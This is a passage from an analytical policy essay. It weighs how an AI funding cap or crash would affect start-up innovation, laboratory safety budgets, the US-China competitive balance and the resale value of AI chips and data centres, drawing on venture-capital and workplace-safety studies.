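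| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| New start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Failed by the end of 2010 | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at IPO, before new money | $376m | $200m |
| Patents in the three years after first funding* | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years* | 8.4 | 5.5 |

*Companies that went public.

Investors had more failures in busy periods, but also bigger successes. For every 100 start-ups funded, companies that later went public were worth about $3.8 billion in total if they began in a busy quarter and $2.6 billion if they began in a quiet one. This suggests that investors had not simply become careless, which should have made their successes worse as well.

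Good opportunities also attract money, so a busy quarter might be one with better ideas. To separate the effect of money from that of better ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount that buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised one to two years earlier. Pension funds and universities often decide how much to put into private investments as a whole, so more money for buyouts tends to mean more for start-ups, whatever the quality of new inventions. The pattern became stronger with this method. It also appeared when they compared investments by the same venture firm, so inexperienced investors arriving in a boom don't fully explain it. The big successes were mainly investments by the most experienced firms.

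In a separate theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors also choose less innovative companies when they expect later funding to be scarce. Investors could protect an unusual project by giving it more money at the start, but they would then lose the benefit of paying in stages. A law that might freeze AI funding at short notice could therefore discourage investment in experimental companies years before anyone used it. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, reviews other research on how booms and busts change which companies get funded and on what terms.

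The average start-up in the 2013 data raised $5.5 million in its first round. A cap of $50 billion would not affect such a company, but a general rise in the cost of capital would. The losses would also spread well beyond AI, since about a fifth of the start-ups in the data worked in biotechnology or health care. Within AI, the discarded projects might include both new ways to train more powerful models and new ways to check whether a model is deceiving its users. Patent counts don't measure how much society would lose from each.

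### What a squeezed laboratory would cut first

A developer that loses funding has to choose between safety research, capabilities research and products. Studies of workplace accidents offer a comparison, because employers also have to pay for safety before they see any benefit.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records at American workplaces to their owners' accounts from 2002 to 2009. Injury rates rose after companies took on more debt. They also examined a tax holiday in 2004, the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price, all of which changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. A typical increase in cash flow (one standard deviation) reduced injury rates by roughly 8% to 12%. Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure.

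Lenders can make this worse. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports more harm to workers when creditors gain influence over companies that have broken their loan terms. The likely reason is pressure to cut costs. AI developers that finance compute with debt could face similar pressure if they miss revenue targets.

But high demand can be dangerous too. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied American metal mines over three decades. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and safety violations by 0.13%. When the price was high, the output lost to an hour of training was worth more. Injuries at a mine fell when the price rose for a different metal that the same owner produced at another mine. The owner then had more cash but no extra reason to hurry work at the first mine.

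A funding cap on AI developers could combine the harmful part of each result, because it would take away cash while leaving demand for better models as strong as before. A market crash that also reduced demand might put less pressure on safety, because developers would gain less from rushing. Making funding conditional on safety work has an advantage over both a cap and a crash, because developers would need to do that work to get the money.

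Unlike safety work in mines, some AI safety work makes the product more useful, because customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions or deletes their files. A developer short of money would probably keep that work. Customers don't yet pay for research on whether a future model might deceive its makers, so the developer would be more likely to postpone it, as a struggling factory postpones maintenance.

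A funding cut would fall on the spending a developer can still cancel. Suppose a developer spends $50 billion a year, $40 billion of it locked into long compute contracts. If its funding falls by $5 billion, it has to halve the $10 billion it spends on researchers, short-term capacity and everything else. It would still have the chips under contract, and would earn the most from them by serving customers.

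The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns products. OpenAI pushed its business tools harder when its revenue stalled in the autumn of 2026. A year earlier, it had added shopping to ChatGPT and considered building a browser, a social network and hardware, according to Computer Weekly's *What happens if Silicon Valley’s AI investment bubble bursts?* But investors were competing to fund OpenAI in 2025, so ambition explains those plans at least as well as a shortage of money.

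Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment work soon after its IPO. That fits the idea that companies with plenty of cash can spend more on safety, but it is only one decision, and the company was also under public pressure. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had run short of money by early December 2026, so their behaviour can't show which budget they would cut first in a shortage.

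A laboratory short of funding would probably first move staff and chips to serving paying customers. That would slow both capabilities and safety research, but long-term safety work would be more vulnerable to cuts. A company can lose customers within months if its models stop improving, but it may not notice the effects of neglecting alignment until something goes badly wrong.

A funding limit could protect safety work by exempting money that pays for published safety research. AI Futures Project suggests starting a similar rule at a low level, such as 5% of a company's compute, so that little would be lost if the company secretly used all of it to improve its models. Companies could also give the compute to outside safety nonprofits. But if a funding limit halved a developer's compute, a 5% minimum would halve as well, so the law would have to set an absolute amount to keep safety research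 at its previous size.

### Would a funding collapse in the US help China?

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit from a crash in American AI investment. US companies would cut staff, raise prices and rely more on defence contracts. Chinese companies, which have both state and private funding and often offer cheaper open models, could then win customers in developing countries. Once a government had built its public services around a Chinese system, switching would be expensive. Its dependence on that system could expose it to espionage or to a shutdown by the supplier.

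Chatham House gave a "performance plateau" in language models as one reason investors might lose faith, but AI systems have since improved faster than their earlier trend. The argument about prices doesn't depend on a plateau, because a company that needs cash may raise its prices even if its models are excellent.

China may also have less to lose from a crash. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *When it all comes crashing down*, that Chinese policy focuses more on using AI in manufacturing, logistics and public services than on building frontier models for their own sake. This supports the prediction that China would gain customers more strongly than the prediction that it would build the most dangerous models first.

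AI Futures Project argues the opposite about capabilities. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but thinks that much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American models (distillation) and use algorithms that Americans discovered. Slower American progress would give them less to copy. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely.

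A rough calculation shows what that could mean for a partial slowdown. Suppose the American lead is six months and Chinese developers currently keep pace. If China would take a year to cover those six months after an American halt, it must progress at half its current speed when it has nothing new to copy. If American progress slowed to half speed instead of stopping, Chinese progress might fall to about three-quarters of its current speed. China would then gain three months on the United States each year and catch up in two years.

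American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so faster American development might only give China better models to steal. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead later.

But AI Futures Project describes regulation that the government could lift if China came too close. A funding collapse is much harder to reverse, because the government can't quickly rehire researchers who have left or complete data centres that nobody started. A deliberate cap is in between, since officials can lift it in a day but investors and builders need longer to respond. The American lead is a matter of months, so a cap that took a year to affect capabilities and another year to reverse would be hard to adjust in time.

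A limit on American money might also push laboratories further towards Gulf investors. The Gulf monarchies want to become centres of AI, as Computer Weekly points out, so a cap that ignored foreign money could strengthen them without slowing the laboratories much.

### Cheap chips after a bust

Newcomers built businesses on the railways and fibre-optic cables that earlier busts left behind, but chips age much faster. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, while companies spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. According to SpaceDaily, the financial analyst Gil Luria estimated that chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years.

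An old chip may not be a bargain even at a 90% discount. Nvidia announced that its Rubin chips would perform 7.5 times as well as the generation before, so an old chip would do about 13% as much work as a new one. If both had the same price when new, the old chip would offer a third more computing power per dollar at 10% of that price, but about a tenth less at 15%. These figures exclude electricity, which costs more for the same work on an older chip. In a panic, the price might drop to 3%, giving buyers more than four times as much computing power per dollar.

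Another difficulty is finding buyers for old chips. Kshirsagar (2025) points out in *AI Chip Lifespans* that the companies most likely to sell them are largely the same ones expected to buy them. A newcomer with three-year-old chips would also have trouble competing with companies that can afford the latest ones. If a funding cap were still in force, independent laboratories might be unable to raise the money to buy old chips, and Google or Meta could buy them instead.

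Power supplies and buildings are likely to be more valuable. American utilities plan to invest about $1.4 trillion in electricity infrastructure between 2025 and 2030, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School thinks much of the local equipment would be of little use if the data centres closed, but long-distance transmission lines would be useful in many possible futures. A later developer that took over a data centre with a working power connection could install new chips and avoid years of waiting.

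A deliberate limit would leave less unused capacity than a sudden crash if it came before companies had built it. A limit imposed after the data centres were finished would make the later catch-up more abrupt, because the next owner would need only new chips and permission to start. AI Futures Project, writing about international agreements, compares unused compute to dry tinder.
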